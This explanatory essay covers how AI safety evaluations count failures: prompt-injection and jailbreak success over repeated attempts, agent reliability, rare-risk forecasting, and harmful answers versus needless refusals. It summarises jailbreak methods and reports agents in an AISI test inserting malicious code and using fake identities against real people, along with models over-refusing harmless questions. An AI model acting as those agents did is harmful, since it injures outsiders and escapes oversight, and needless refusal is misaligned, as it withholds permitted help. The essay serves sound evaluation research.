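Repetition also matters in tests of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Researchers call it agent hijacking when the agent carries out the attacker's task. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a study of such attacks on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average across five malicious tasks. When the researchers made each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%.

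If one success in 25 attempts was enough to count, then the other 20%, averaged over the five tasks, were attacks that failed every time. The average also combined goals of very different severity. One task was to send a harmless email to a stranger, while another was to steal and delete a user's files and demand a ransom. CAISI found a low success rate for the data theft but argued that its consequences still made it a serious risk. Repeated attempts give a better estimate of whether an attacker reaches a goal, but they do not help an evaluator decide how much weight to give each goal.

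Some developers now publish success rates by number of attempts in their system cards, the reports on testing that accompany a new model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for 1, 10 and 100 attempts on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, and VentureBeat gives figures for Opus 4.6 after 1 and 200. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the July 2026 card for Opus 5, which uses 1 and 15. In the table, the figures for one attempt are the share of single attempts that succeeded. The other figures are the share of series of attempts in which at least one attempt succeeded.

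| Model and test | 1 attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |
| Opus 4.6 using a graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment, no safeguards | 0% | 0% within 200 |
| Opus 4.8, indirect prompt injection (IPI) benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Opus 5, IPI benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |

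Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 differ by a fraction of a percentage point in the first column, but by 3.5 points over 15 attempts. The gap with other companies' models is larger, with rates within 15 attempts of 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For Opus 4.6 with a graphical interface, safeguards lowered the rate within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, so most series still ended in a successful attack.

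The rows for different tests are not comparable, even after allowing for the number of attempts. The IPI benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, according to TechFeed, and Anthropic adopted it because Claude models had nearly saturated its predecessor. The fall from 33.6% for Opus 4.5 to 2.0% for Opus 5 therefore reflects changes in both the model and the test. The rate also depends on the strength of the attacker. On the IPI benchmark, 0.5% of single attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded, but VentureBeat reports a rate of 7.03% in a coding environment against a tool that adapts its attacks to the model. Safeguards reduced that rate to 2.09%.

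Anthropic's browser tests use another denominator, the number of web environments tested, which is 129. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers succeeded in none of them against Opus 5 in Anthropic's own software. By the 3/*n* rule, this result is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3% across similar environments, so it is too early to call the problem solved. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Opus 5.5 describes that model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection evaluation it reports.

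Public competitions offer a harsher test because many people look for weaknesses at once. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* introduces the results of one, published jointly by CAISI, Gray Swan, AISI and several AI developers. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of them (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% between models. A developer comparing defences would care more about these rates, but an attacker choosing a target would care more that all 13 models failed at least once.

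### Agents that must succeed every time

Yao and colleagues built τ-bench to test agents in conversations with customers. A second language model simulates the customer, so the wording changes from trial to trial while the request stays the same. The agent must follow the company's rules, and an automatic check compares the company's final database with the correct one. On 115 retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of trials, but its pass^8, the probability of succeeding in all eight trials of a task, was about 25%.

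Models newer than GPT-4o still have the problem. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys. An agent that does such a task correctly is marked as failing every time, and repeated runs cannot show that the benchmark is at fault.

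Their twelve measures cover four properties:

- consistency, or whether repeated runs give similar results;
- robustness to rephrased requests, tool failures and changes in the environment;
- predictability, or whether the agent's stated confidence indicates when it will fail;
- safety, which in this study means how often the agent breaks rules and how severe the violations are.

The measure closest to pass^k is outcome consistency. For *T* tasks, with *p̂ₜ* the share of successful runs on task *t*, it is:

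*C*ₒᵤₜ = (1/*T*) Σ (2*p̂ₜ* − 1)²

A task adds 1 to the sum if the agent always succeeds *or always fails*, 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. The invented agents below have the same average but differ on every other measure.

| Measure, over 100 tasks with 5 runs each | Agent A solves 60 tasks every time and the rest never | Agent B solves every task in 3 runs of 5 |
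|---|---|---|
| Average success | 60% | 60% |
| pass@5 | 60% | 100% |
| pass^5 | 60% | 0% |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.04 |

A business could give Agent A the 60 tasks it can do and keep people on the other 40. Agent B is more useful to someone who can easily check each result and run the agent again. Outcome consistency cannot replace a success rate, since an agent that failed every task every time would also score 1. With only five runs per task, the score also somewhat overstates consistency. An agent whose every run was a coin toss would score 0.2 on average, though its true consistency on this scale is 0.

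Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency in all 15 models, and a clear gap between pass@k and pass^k. Over 24 months of releases, the models' overall reliability score rose only slightly, while accuracy improved much more. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. They used only two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each. They also set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, which may make the agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

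The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability but leaves out safety, for a reason similar to the general argument against averages. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% has a safety score of 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99, and averaging that with the other scores would hide the catastrophes. Rabanser and colleagues prefer to treat any decline in safety as a separate, hard constraint. They did not test attacks, so their safety score measures harm done during ordinary work.

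In March 2026 members of the same group sent NIST recommendations on its draft guide to benchmark evaluations. The draft treats the number of trials per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement of the protocol, though the guide is voluntary and evaluators would not be bound by it. It also asks NIST to tell evaluators not to present a single run as evidence of reliable capability, and to have them report the variance between runs on each task, the worst outcomes and the spread of severity among failures.

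The group's five runs per task are enough to tell Agent A from Agent B, but not to certify an agent for work where failures have serious consequences. At 95% confidence, five successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%, and ruling out a rate below 99% on one task would take 299 successes in a row.

### Which *k* to use

Critics object that *k* is arbitrary and that a large enough value makes any system look bad. Mathematically, they are mostly right. As *k* grows, pass@k approaches 100% on any goal where each independent attempt has some fixed chance of working, and pass^k approaches zero on any task where each run has some fixed chance of failing. The only exceptions are goals on which no attempt ever works and tasks that never fail, like the 60 that Agent A always solves. The choice of *k* can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one model always gives in on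 5% of attack goals and never on the others, while a second gives in 1% of the time on every goal. The first has the higher attack success rate with one attempt per goal (5% against 1%), but the second has the higher rate with ten independent attempts (about 10% against 5%).

| Attempts per goal | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 5% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 5% | 63% |

The second model looks safer at one attempt and far more dangerous at 100. A developer who chose *k* after seeing the results could publish whichever row made its model look better.

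But an average over single trials also depends on a choice of *k*, because it sets *k* to 1. It is better to publish the rate at several values of *k*, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.5, provided the developer fixes those values before the test. Several values also show whether the rate stops rising, which would suggest that repeated attempts won't achieve some goals, as in the CAISI study. A rate that is still rising at 100 attempts gives no such reassurance.

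The *k* used for a headline figure should reflect what an attempt costs the attacker. A full run on AISI's practice network can use 100 million tokens, which limits how often a poorly funded criminal would try. An attacker who puts a malicious instruction on a public web page gets another attempt, at no extra cost, every time an agent reads the page, so even a *k* of 100 may be too low. Defenders can lower *k* by closing the accounts of people who keep trying or by responding to alerts. AISI's networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. On a well-defended network, an attacker who fails once might not get another attempt, and the April version's 30% would be more relevant than its 92%.

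The natural value of k in pass^k is the number of jobs an agent does before a person checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues similarly distinguish assistants whose output a person reviews from agents that act alone. They note that an agent with a 90% success rate may be a useful assistant but unacceptable without supervision.

Repeating the same attack also only crudely imitates a determined attacker, who would change tactics after a failure. In one of its four test environments, CAISI raised the success rate from 11% with the strongest existing attack to 81% with a new one developed for the model. Repeating the same attacks 25 times raised the average success rate only from 57% to 80%. The two comparisons involve different sets of tasks, but they suggest that a figure for 100 attempts with weak attacks can understate the risk.

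## Whether a rate in one unit can be converted into another

If evaluators could calculate a per-session rate from a per-response rate, and the reverse, the choice between them would be a matter of presentation. Anyone who disliked the published figure could convert it. The usual conversion assumes that attempts are independent and that each has the same probability *p* of drawing out a failure. The probability of at least one failure in *k* attempts is then:

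1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose two models both fail on 1% of responses. The first has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt at any request, so after 100 attempts at each request it has failed at least once on about 63% of them, like the model in the previous section. The second always fails on 1% of requests and never on the others, so after 100 attempts at each it has still failed on only 1% of them.

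The formula gives the correct rate for the first model but a far too high rate for the second, and the 1% average alone does not distinguish them. In an intermediate case, a model that fails 10% of the time on a tenth of requests also averages 1%, and after 100 attempts at each request it would have failed at least once on about 10% of them.

The formula does work for an attacker who would accept any harmful answer. If they send 100 different requests, picked at random, they have a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer with either model. Each attempt is a fresh draw from the same population of requests, so the average rate is enough to calculate the result. By contrast, an attacker who wants an answer to one particular request has a 63% chance with the first model and a 1% chance with the second.

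For repeated attempts at the same requests, the evaluator has to apply the formula to each request and average the results:

rate within *k* attempts = (1/*n*) Σ [1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)^*k*]

Here *pᵢ* is the probability of a failure on request *i*, and *n* is the number of requests. If we know only the average of the *pᵢ*, we can give only a range for the rate within *k* attempts. The lower bound is the average itself. The upper bound is the simple formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, with *p* set to the average. The formula flattens out as *p* rises, so unequal probabilities give a lower rate than equal ones with the same average. For an average of 1% and 100 attempts, the range is 1% to 63%, and the two invented models are at its ends.

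The prompt-injection and hijacking results in the previous section fall inside their ranges, some of them a long way below the top.

| Test | 1 attempt | Repeated attempts, measured | Repeated attempts, by the simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI's hijacking study | 57% | 80% within 25 | over 99.9% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
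| Opus 4.8, IPI benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |

For Opus 4.5, the formula's estimate is slightly too high at ten attempts and badly wrong at 100. Attempts succeed early on the easier requests or scenarios, so the ones that remain are harder than average.

The upper limit also depends on the attempts being independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal may be more likely to succeed on the tenth attempt than on the first, so their overall success rate could be higher than the formula gives.

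### What item-level data can settle

Conversion therefore requires the distribution of failure probabilities across items, which an evaluator can estimate only from results recorded item by item. The number of trials per item also limits how many attempts the converted rate can cover. The invented test of 200 requests had five trials per request, so the pass@k estimator can't be used for more than five attempts.

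Beyond five attempts, the rate depends on the 188 requests that never failed. If the model never fails on them, the rate within 100 attempts is 6.0%. If it has a 0.3% chance of failing on each attempt at these requests, the rate is about 30%. The data don't quite rule out this second case at the usual 95% level, because there would still be about a 6% chance that all 940 trials of those requests would pass.

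### The best of 392 responses against a single response

Researchers have compared rates in different units without converting them. Chouldechova and colleagues examine one such case, in which Huang and colleagues compared two ways to jailbreak Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model that Meta released in 2023. Huang and colleagues reported attack success rates of 0.89 for the new method, Generation Exploitation, and 0.31 for an established one, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG).

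GCG adds a string of characters to the harmful request and improves the string over 500 steps. Huang and colleagues generated one response per request with the final string. Generation Exploitation doesn't change the request but varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. Huang and colleagues tried 49 settings and generated eight responses with each, for a total of 392 responses per request. A scoring model picked the most promising one, and the grader then decided whether it was harmful.

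So 0.89 is roughly the share of requests for which at least one of 392 responses succeeded, while 0.31 is the share for which a single response did. A request with a 1% chance of drawing out a harmful answer on each try has a 98% chance of drawing out at least one in 392 independent tries. Generation Exploitation may be the better method, but comparing these two numbers doesn't establish that. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test that would also give GCG 392 tries, using the strings from its intermediate steps.

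A rerun of the experiment tested how much of the high score came from the settings and how much from the number of tries. It used the same 100 requests, with 49 responses to each request at every setting. On the 13B model, the single-response success rate stayed near 0.2 at most settings and changed noticeably only at the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose as the settings made the output more random.

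The records for individual requests explain the difference. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on any one try, while others went from practically no chance of success to a small one. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average. But a small chance per try adds up over 49 tries, so the second group raised the repeated-attempt rate. In effect, raising the temperature made a model that resembled the second invented model more like the first. The pattern was less clear on the smaller 7B chat model, where the single-response rate also rose with temperature.

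In another test, Chouldechova and colleagues sent unmodified requests repeatedly. They took 160 requests from Chu and colleagues' comparison of 17 jailbreaking methods, which allowed each method about 50 tries per request but the unmodified request only one. With 50 responses per request at a temperature of 2.0, the unmodified requests had a success rate of 0.83 on Llama 2 7B Chat. The best of the 17 methods had a reported rate of 0.88, and most of the others were below 0.6. The 0.83 and 0.88 figures come from different graders, so the gap between them means little. But much of the jailbreaking methods' apparent advantage over unmodified requests may come from the extra tries.

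These rates aren't evidence about current models, since Llama 2 is old and is used here to test a definition. The study also shows how hard it is to correct a comparison afterwards. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments because the existing records weren't detailed enough to reanalyse. The papers they reviewed often defined attack success ambiguously, and the accompanying code often left out the calculation.

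### Giving every attack the same budget

Evaluators can avoid the conversion problem by allowing every attack the same number of tries. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, propose a protocol that does this. They define ASR@*B* as the share of harmful requests for which at least one of up to *B* responses succeeds:

ASR@*B* = (1/*n*) Σ *sᵢ*(*B*)

*sᵢ*(*B*) is 1 if the grader marks a success on request *i* within *B* target calls, and 0 otherwise. A target call is one response generated by the model under attack. Refusals, blocked responses, failed generations and responses used in an attack's warm-up phase all count. A batch of ten responses counts as ten calls. Testing on a request stops at the first success. He and colleagues report the average number of calls used and the success rate at every budget from 1 to 100.

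The reason given for counting calls to the target model is that every attack has to make them and anyone can count them. Providers also restrict them, through rate limits and account suspensions. An alternative is to add up the computing power that all the models in an attack use, but outsiders can't measure that for a closed model.

He et al. tested 11 attacks on 200 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. Two of the attacks, TAP and Best-of-N, swapped ranks on Llama 3.1 8B. TAP uses a second language model to write and refine many versions of a request. Best-of-N makes random changes to the request and tries again.

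| Attack on Llama 3.1 8B | Success within 5 calls | Success within 100 calls | Average calls used, with a limit of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 60.5% | 91.5% | 16.2 |
| Best-of-N | 43.5% | 96.0% | 27.4 |

The simple formula cannot produce such a reversal, because an attack with a higher probability of success per attempt stays ahead for every *k*. A change of order therefore proves that, for at least one of the attacks, the attempts are not equally likely to succeed or not independent.

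TAP's lead at five calls is large. Best-of-N's lead at 100 calls is nine requests out of 200, which chance might explain, and Best-of-N used more calls to gain it. The order also depends on the target: against GPT-4o, TAP reached 85.0% within 100 calls and Best-of-N reached 54.5%.

Some attacks stop improving after a fixed number of calls. CodeAttack consists of eight fixed templates that disguise a request as a programming task. He et al. ran each template once at temperature zero, where a repeat should produce the same answer, so the attack's success rate after eight calls is also its rate after 100. A single template succeeded on 62% of requests against Llama 3.1 8B, and Best-of-N needed more than ten calls to do better. An evaluator who applied the formula to that 62% would predict near-certain success within ten attempts, even though repeating the same template would add nothing.

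A shared budget makes the comparison fair for only one resource. ReNeLLM, another of the 11 attacks, had the highest average success rate across five target models, 98.7%, and needed only 3.9 target calls per request. But it may call a second model several times to rewrite the request before each of those calls. He and colleagues record such calls separately, and no attack that relied on a second model used the fewest calls of both kinds at every success level they checked. Their protocol doesn't measure tokens, price, or the human work of writing templates, and it doesn't yet cover attacks that take several conversation turns.

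### Forecasting failures too rare to see in a test

A budget of 100 calls is tiny next to the use of a popular model, which may handle billions of requests a day. If *n* different requests arrive once each, the probability of at least one failure is:

1 − ∏(1 − *pᵢ*)

This formula allows each request its own probability, but someone still has to supply the probabilities. If a test of 900 requests produces no failures, the evaluator has an upper bound on the average probability of failure but little idea of the worst cases. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to learn more from such a test. A request that the model refused may still have had a one in 10,000 chance of drawing out a harmful answer, and that chance can be measured.

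They first estimated *p* for every test request. In most experiments they did this by computing the probability that the model would write one specific harmful answer, which takes little compute. They then converted each *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), which spreads out the very small values. For the ten requests with the highest scores, they fitted a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. Extending the line to a share of one in 90,000 gives a forecast for the worst request among 90,000.

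The forecasts were tested on 100,000 generated requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Each forecast used a small sample to predict the worst request in a much larger one. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. Forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of the misuse cases. Across all combinations of sample sizes, forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time.

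Accuracy within a factor of ten is enough to distinguish a risk of one in a thousand from one in a billion, but not to compare two models whose rates differ by a factor of three. Jones and colleagues report an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the requests instead of the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the top-ten method.

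One weakness is that the forecasts depend on ten requests, and a different sample would have a different top ten. Another is that they track one exact answer, though a model can give the same dangerous information in many wordings. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a telltale word. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

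These results cover at most three orders of magnitude, and the gap between a test and a real deployment could be much larger. The small and large samples also came from the same source, and no experiment in the study allowed for the way real attackers change their requests in response to the model. The models date from 2024, so the method would need checking on newer ones before a developer relied on it.

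### From actions to runs

Sessions are harder to convert than repeated single requests, because what happens early in a session affects what happens later. But there is an exact relation between the two units, whatever the dependence:

share of sessions that fail = (failures per response × responses per session) / failures per failing session

Suppose that 1% of responses are harmful and the average session has 20 responses. If each failing session contains one harmful response, 20% of sessions fail. If harmful responses cluster, with ten in each failing session, only 2% fail. The formula for independent attempts would give 18% in both cases. So readers can convert a developer's rate per response into a rate per session only if the developer also publishes the average number of responses per session and the average number of harmful responses per failing session.

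The same relation holds for agents, with actions in place of responses. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation in July in which AI agents acted against real people and organisations on the open internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept it. AISI ran seven models on two practice networks, for 122 runs, and found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the runs. So 8.2% of runs had at least one unsanctioned action, and the average was 0.16 actions per run. The second figure is the first multiplied by 1.9, the average number of actions in an affected run.

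These totals alone don't show which model was worse. Seventeen of the 19 actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, but that could be because Mythos 5 had most of the runs. AISI gives enough detail to check whether that is the reason.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Actions | Actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (20.9%) | 17 | 0.40 |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (2.9%) | 2 | 0.06 |
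| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 122 | 10 (8.2%) | 19 | 0.16 |

Mythos 5's rate is about seven times GPT‑5.6 Sol's in either unit, because the two models took about the same number of actions per affected run. If the runs were independent, Sol would have so few of the two models' ten affected runs by chance less than 2% of the time.

The runs were not independent, though. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts on GitHub, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity by Mythos 5, so nine affected runs are weaker evidence than nine separate decisions to break the rules would be. Some prompts were also misconfigured, which led agents to believe they could not solve the task within its limits. If Mythos 5 got more of those prompts than Sol did, part of the difference between them comes from the misconfiguration.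 The count of actions also depends on how the evaluator divides them, since a fake identity and the message sent from it could reasonably be recorded as one action or two.

The evidence on the other five models is much weaker. AISI's summary doesn't break down their 44 runs by model. An even split would give each model about nine runs, and finding no unsanctioned actions in nine independent runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 28%.

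Rates in the same unit are not necessarily comparable either. Anthropic's review of its own cyber evaluations first found 6 affected runs in 141,006. AISI's rate per run is about 1,900 times higher, but AISI counted any out-of-scope action against real people or organisations, while Anthropic counted break-ins to real systems. AISI's runs also all came from one hard exercise with open internet access and the developers' cyber filters switched off.

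## Which behaviour counts as a failure: harmful answers and needless refusals

AISI and Anthropic counted different kinds of agent conduct. Tests of ordinary requests differ more fundamentally in what they count as a failure. A model fails under the refusal-based definition when it doesn't refuse a harmful request. It fails under the harm-based definition when its reply makes harm more likely, so a refusal can also be a failure. The table applies both definitions to invented replies.

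| Request | Reply | Refusal-based verdict | Harm-based verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to write ransomware that spreads through a company's network | A flat refusal | Pass | Pass |
| The same | Advice on how companies stop such attacks, with no attack code | Depends on the grader | Pass |
| The same | Attack code that doesn't work | Fail | Arguably a pass |
| A question about suicide methods from someone in crisis | A flat refusal | Pass | Fail |
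| How to store ammunition safely at home | A flat refusal | Outside the test | Fail, if the user then stores it unsafely |

### The case for each definition

Refusals are easy to recognise because the grader only has to decide whether the model complied. Chouldechova and colleagues note that the grader can be a simple program that searches the reply for certain strings. Anyone can rerun that program and get the same count. Judging harm takes more knowledge, since it may take a chemist to decide whether a set of instructions would work, and a second chemist may disagree. The refusal-based definition also suits requests that can't be answered both usefully and safely, such as one for a nerve agent recipe, because almost any reply that complies is harmful. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, most jailbreaking studies equate safety with refusal, although researchers increasingly question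 the practice.

The harm-based definition is closer to what people want from a safe model. Anthropic adopts it in its guidance of 13 November 2026 and also has evaluators measure how severe the harm would be. It objects to using refusal rates alone because they may not capture the behaviour that developers want to prevent, a problem of construct validity. Ryan reports that a model that refuses every question about suicide could score well on refusals while offering no support and directing nobody to human help. For biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic wants models to engage with legitimate requests but withhold operational details that would enable harm.

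Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reports on research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to help. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce published a test of 77 model variants on 14 kinds of behaviour, using more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users in crisis. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but sometimes struggled with creative writing and roleplay about suicide. Counting refusals helps little with those requests, because a story about suicide may be legitimate fiction, a sign of danger, or both.

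The harm-based definition is weak because "more likely" needs a baseline. If evaluators compare every reply with a refusal, a refusal leaves the risk unchanged and can never count as a failure. To count the refusal of a suicidal user as a failure, they have to compare it with a better reply the model could have given, and nobody can observe what that reply would have led to. In practice, experts write down what an appropriate reply contains, and the grader checks for it. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic recommends involving psychologists, biologists and political scientists, depending on the risk. Two companies that consult different experts may therefore publish harm-based rates that are hard to compare.

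The refusal-based definition is harder to apply to agents, because it covers only harmful requests and an agent can do harm while working on a legitimate one. OpenAI describes GPT‑6.2 system cards that include tests of whether agents expose sensitive data, exceed their permissions, or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. The right behaviour in such a test is often to do the user's task without breaking the rules, which a refusal rate does little to measure.

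### Whole conversations

Anthropic also recommends grading whole conversations. In an example that Business Standard retells, a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but together they can reveal an intention to target vulnerable people. An evaluator who graded the replies one at a time might find no failures in a conversation that helped someone plan a fraud. Converting the per-reply results into a per-conversation rate wouldn't reveal the failure, because the harm isn't in any single reply.

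In Anthropic's approach, as in τ-bench, a second model plays the user. The tested model fails the conversation if it gives an inappropriate reply at any point. Anthropic had seen the need for such tests in May 2025, when long conversations, and ones presented as research or education, sometimes led its models to give replies that were not clearly harmless.

Like other per-session rates, the results are comparable only if the conversations are of similar length. The any-reply rule also treats all inappropriate replies alike, so if needless refusals count as inappropriate, a single one fails the conversation just as a usable attack plan does. Evaluators can avoid this by reporting conversations that failed because of needless refusals separately from those that failed because of harmful answers.

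### Reporting both errors

Anthropic advises developers to measure both compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. Either rate is easy to improve on its own, since a model can avoid harmful answers by refusing everything and needless refusals by answering everything.

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 is an early example of paired reporting. Anthropic sent each model tens of thousands of simple prompts that clearly violated its usage policy, and tens of thousands of harmless ones on sensitive subjects, such as how to recognise signs of forced labour. An automatic grader scored both sets. Anthropic published the result for the violating prompts as a "harmless response rate", which the table converts to a failure rate so that lower is better in both columns.

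| Model | Harmful replies to violating requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.57% | 0.07% |
| Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards | 1.24% | no figure |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.01% | 0.23% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.04% | 0.45% |

The second row gives no figure for needless refusals, so readers can't tell how the extra safeguards affect ordinary users. The card also switches between the two definitions of failure. The published metric is the share of harmless replies, but the accompanying text describes it as the share of requests that the models refused. A partial answer with nothing dangerous in it would count towards the first share but not the second.

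Reducing one of these errors can increase the other. Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* explains that training for helpfulness may push a model towards harmful behaviour, while too much emphasis on harmlessness can make it withhold information even when a request is innocent. But a model that is better at distinguishing harmful requests from innocent ones can reduce both errors. When Sonnet 4 reasoned at length before answering, its rate of harmful replies fell from 1.41% to 0.60% and its rate of needless refusals fell from 0.43% to 0.03%.

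When one model gives fewer harmful replies but another refuses fewer harmless requests, the choice between them depends on how common harmful requests are and how much worse a harmful reply is than a needless refusal. Compared with Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 gave harmful replies 0.53 percentage points more often and refused harmless requests 0.38 points less often. If, for illustration, these rates held in real use and one request in 1,000 were harmful, Opus 4 would give about 5 more harmful replies and about 3,800 fewer needless refusals per million requests. Sonnet 3.7 would then be the better choice only if a harmful reply were more than about 700 times as bad as a needless refusal, which is easy to believe if the reply helps with a biological weapon but hard to believe if it is an offensive joke.

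The tension also appears in tests of factual accuracy. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in its hallucination tests, which limited their usefulness, and still had low accuracy on the questions they answered. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but hallucinated more.

### Metrics that point in different directions

A reader also needs to know whether a high number is good. Four metrics in the Claude 4 card show how easy it is to get this wrong.

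| Metric | What it counts | Test set | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless response rate | Replies judged harmless | Simple, clearly violating requests | Higher |
| Over-refusal rate | Refusals | Harmless requests on sensitive subjects | Lower |
| Attack prevention score | Prompt injections that fail | About 600 scenarios | Higher |
| StrongREJECT "best score" | Requests on which at least one jailbreak works | Harmful requests reworked by an attacking model | Lower |

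The "best score" is the attacker's best result, so a lower score means the model was more resistant. With standard thinking, the best score was 18.21% against Opus 4 and 6.71% against Sonnet 4.

Another metric in the card combines the two errors. For malicious coding, Anthropic averaged the results of three tests, one with 150 clearly prohibited tasks and two with 50 tasks each, which covered borderline harmful and harmless requests. Opus 4 scored 88%. If the three tests count equally and one of them rewards help with harmless tasks, a model could score 88% by refusing 36% of the harmless tasks and handling all the others correctly. Another model could get the same score by complying with 36% of the prohibited tasks and making no other mistakes. A company deciding whether to release either model would want to know which error it makes.

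Newer cards are no easier to compare. Google's November 2025 card for Gemini 3 Pro gave content-safety results as changes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a negative number meaning fewer violations, so readers couldn't tell how many violations remained. The tests in OpenAI's GPT‑6.2 cards place agents in environments designed to draw out known kinds of misbehaviour, and a lower rate is better. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, reports somewhat lower harmlessness scores in the November 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model with different safeguards. He finds most of the rates still very high and suspects that the model is often right and the scoring rubric wrong. He doesn't review individual replies to support this, but the suspicion is reasonable when scores are near the maximum, because the few remaining failures may include many disputed cases.

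### Partial answers

OpenAI moved away from refusal as the standard with GPT‑5, released in August 2025. It had trained earlier models to either answer a request in full or refuse it. The newer method, called safe completion, bases the training reward on the reply, multiplying a safety score by a helpfulness score. A dangerous reply therefore gets a low reward however useful it is, and a bare refusal gets a low reward because it hardly helps. The method mainly targets dual-use questions, where the same information serves honest and harmful purposes and the user's intent is unclear. In answering one, a model might explain the general principle but leave out the quantities.

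When a model starts giving safe partial answers to risky requests it would once have refused, its failure rate can rise under one definition and fall under another. Suppose an older model receives 100 risky requests, refuses 90 and gives harmful answers to 10. A newer one refuses 30, gives safe partial answers to 65 and harmful answers to 5. The failure rate rises from 10% to 70% if every response other than a refusal counts as a failure, but falls from 10% to 5% if only harmful answers count.

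Anthropic made a similar change in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, cutting unnecessary refusals by 45% by encouraging safe, helpful replies to ambiguous prompts. The Claude 4 system card reports that, in ambiguous cases judged by human raters, the new models gave high-level information more often and refused outright less often than 3.7 Sonnet, at a similar level of harmlessness. Comparing refusal rates from before and after such changes gives poor evidence of whether models have become safer.

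### Errors in the request set

Both error rates are accurate only if the requests have been correctly labelled as harmful or harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 10 supposedly harmful political requests from one jailbreaking study. One clearly broke the provider's policy, seven were borderline and two did not break it. A model that refused the clear violation and answered the other nine would have a 90% failure rate on the refusal-based definition, even though it never clearly broke the policy. Ten requests on one subject can't show how common such errors are elsewhere, but even a few matter when failure rates are near 1%. If 1% of the "harmful" requests are actually harmless, a model that responds correctly to every request will still have a refusal-based failure rate of 1%.

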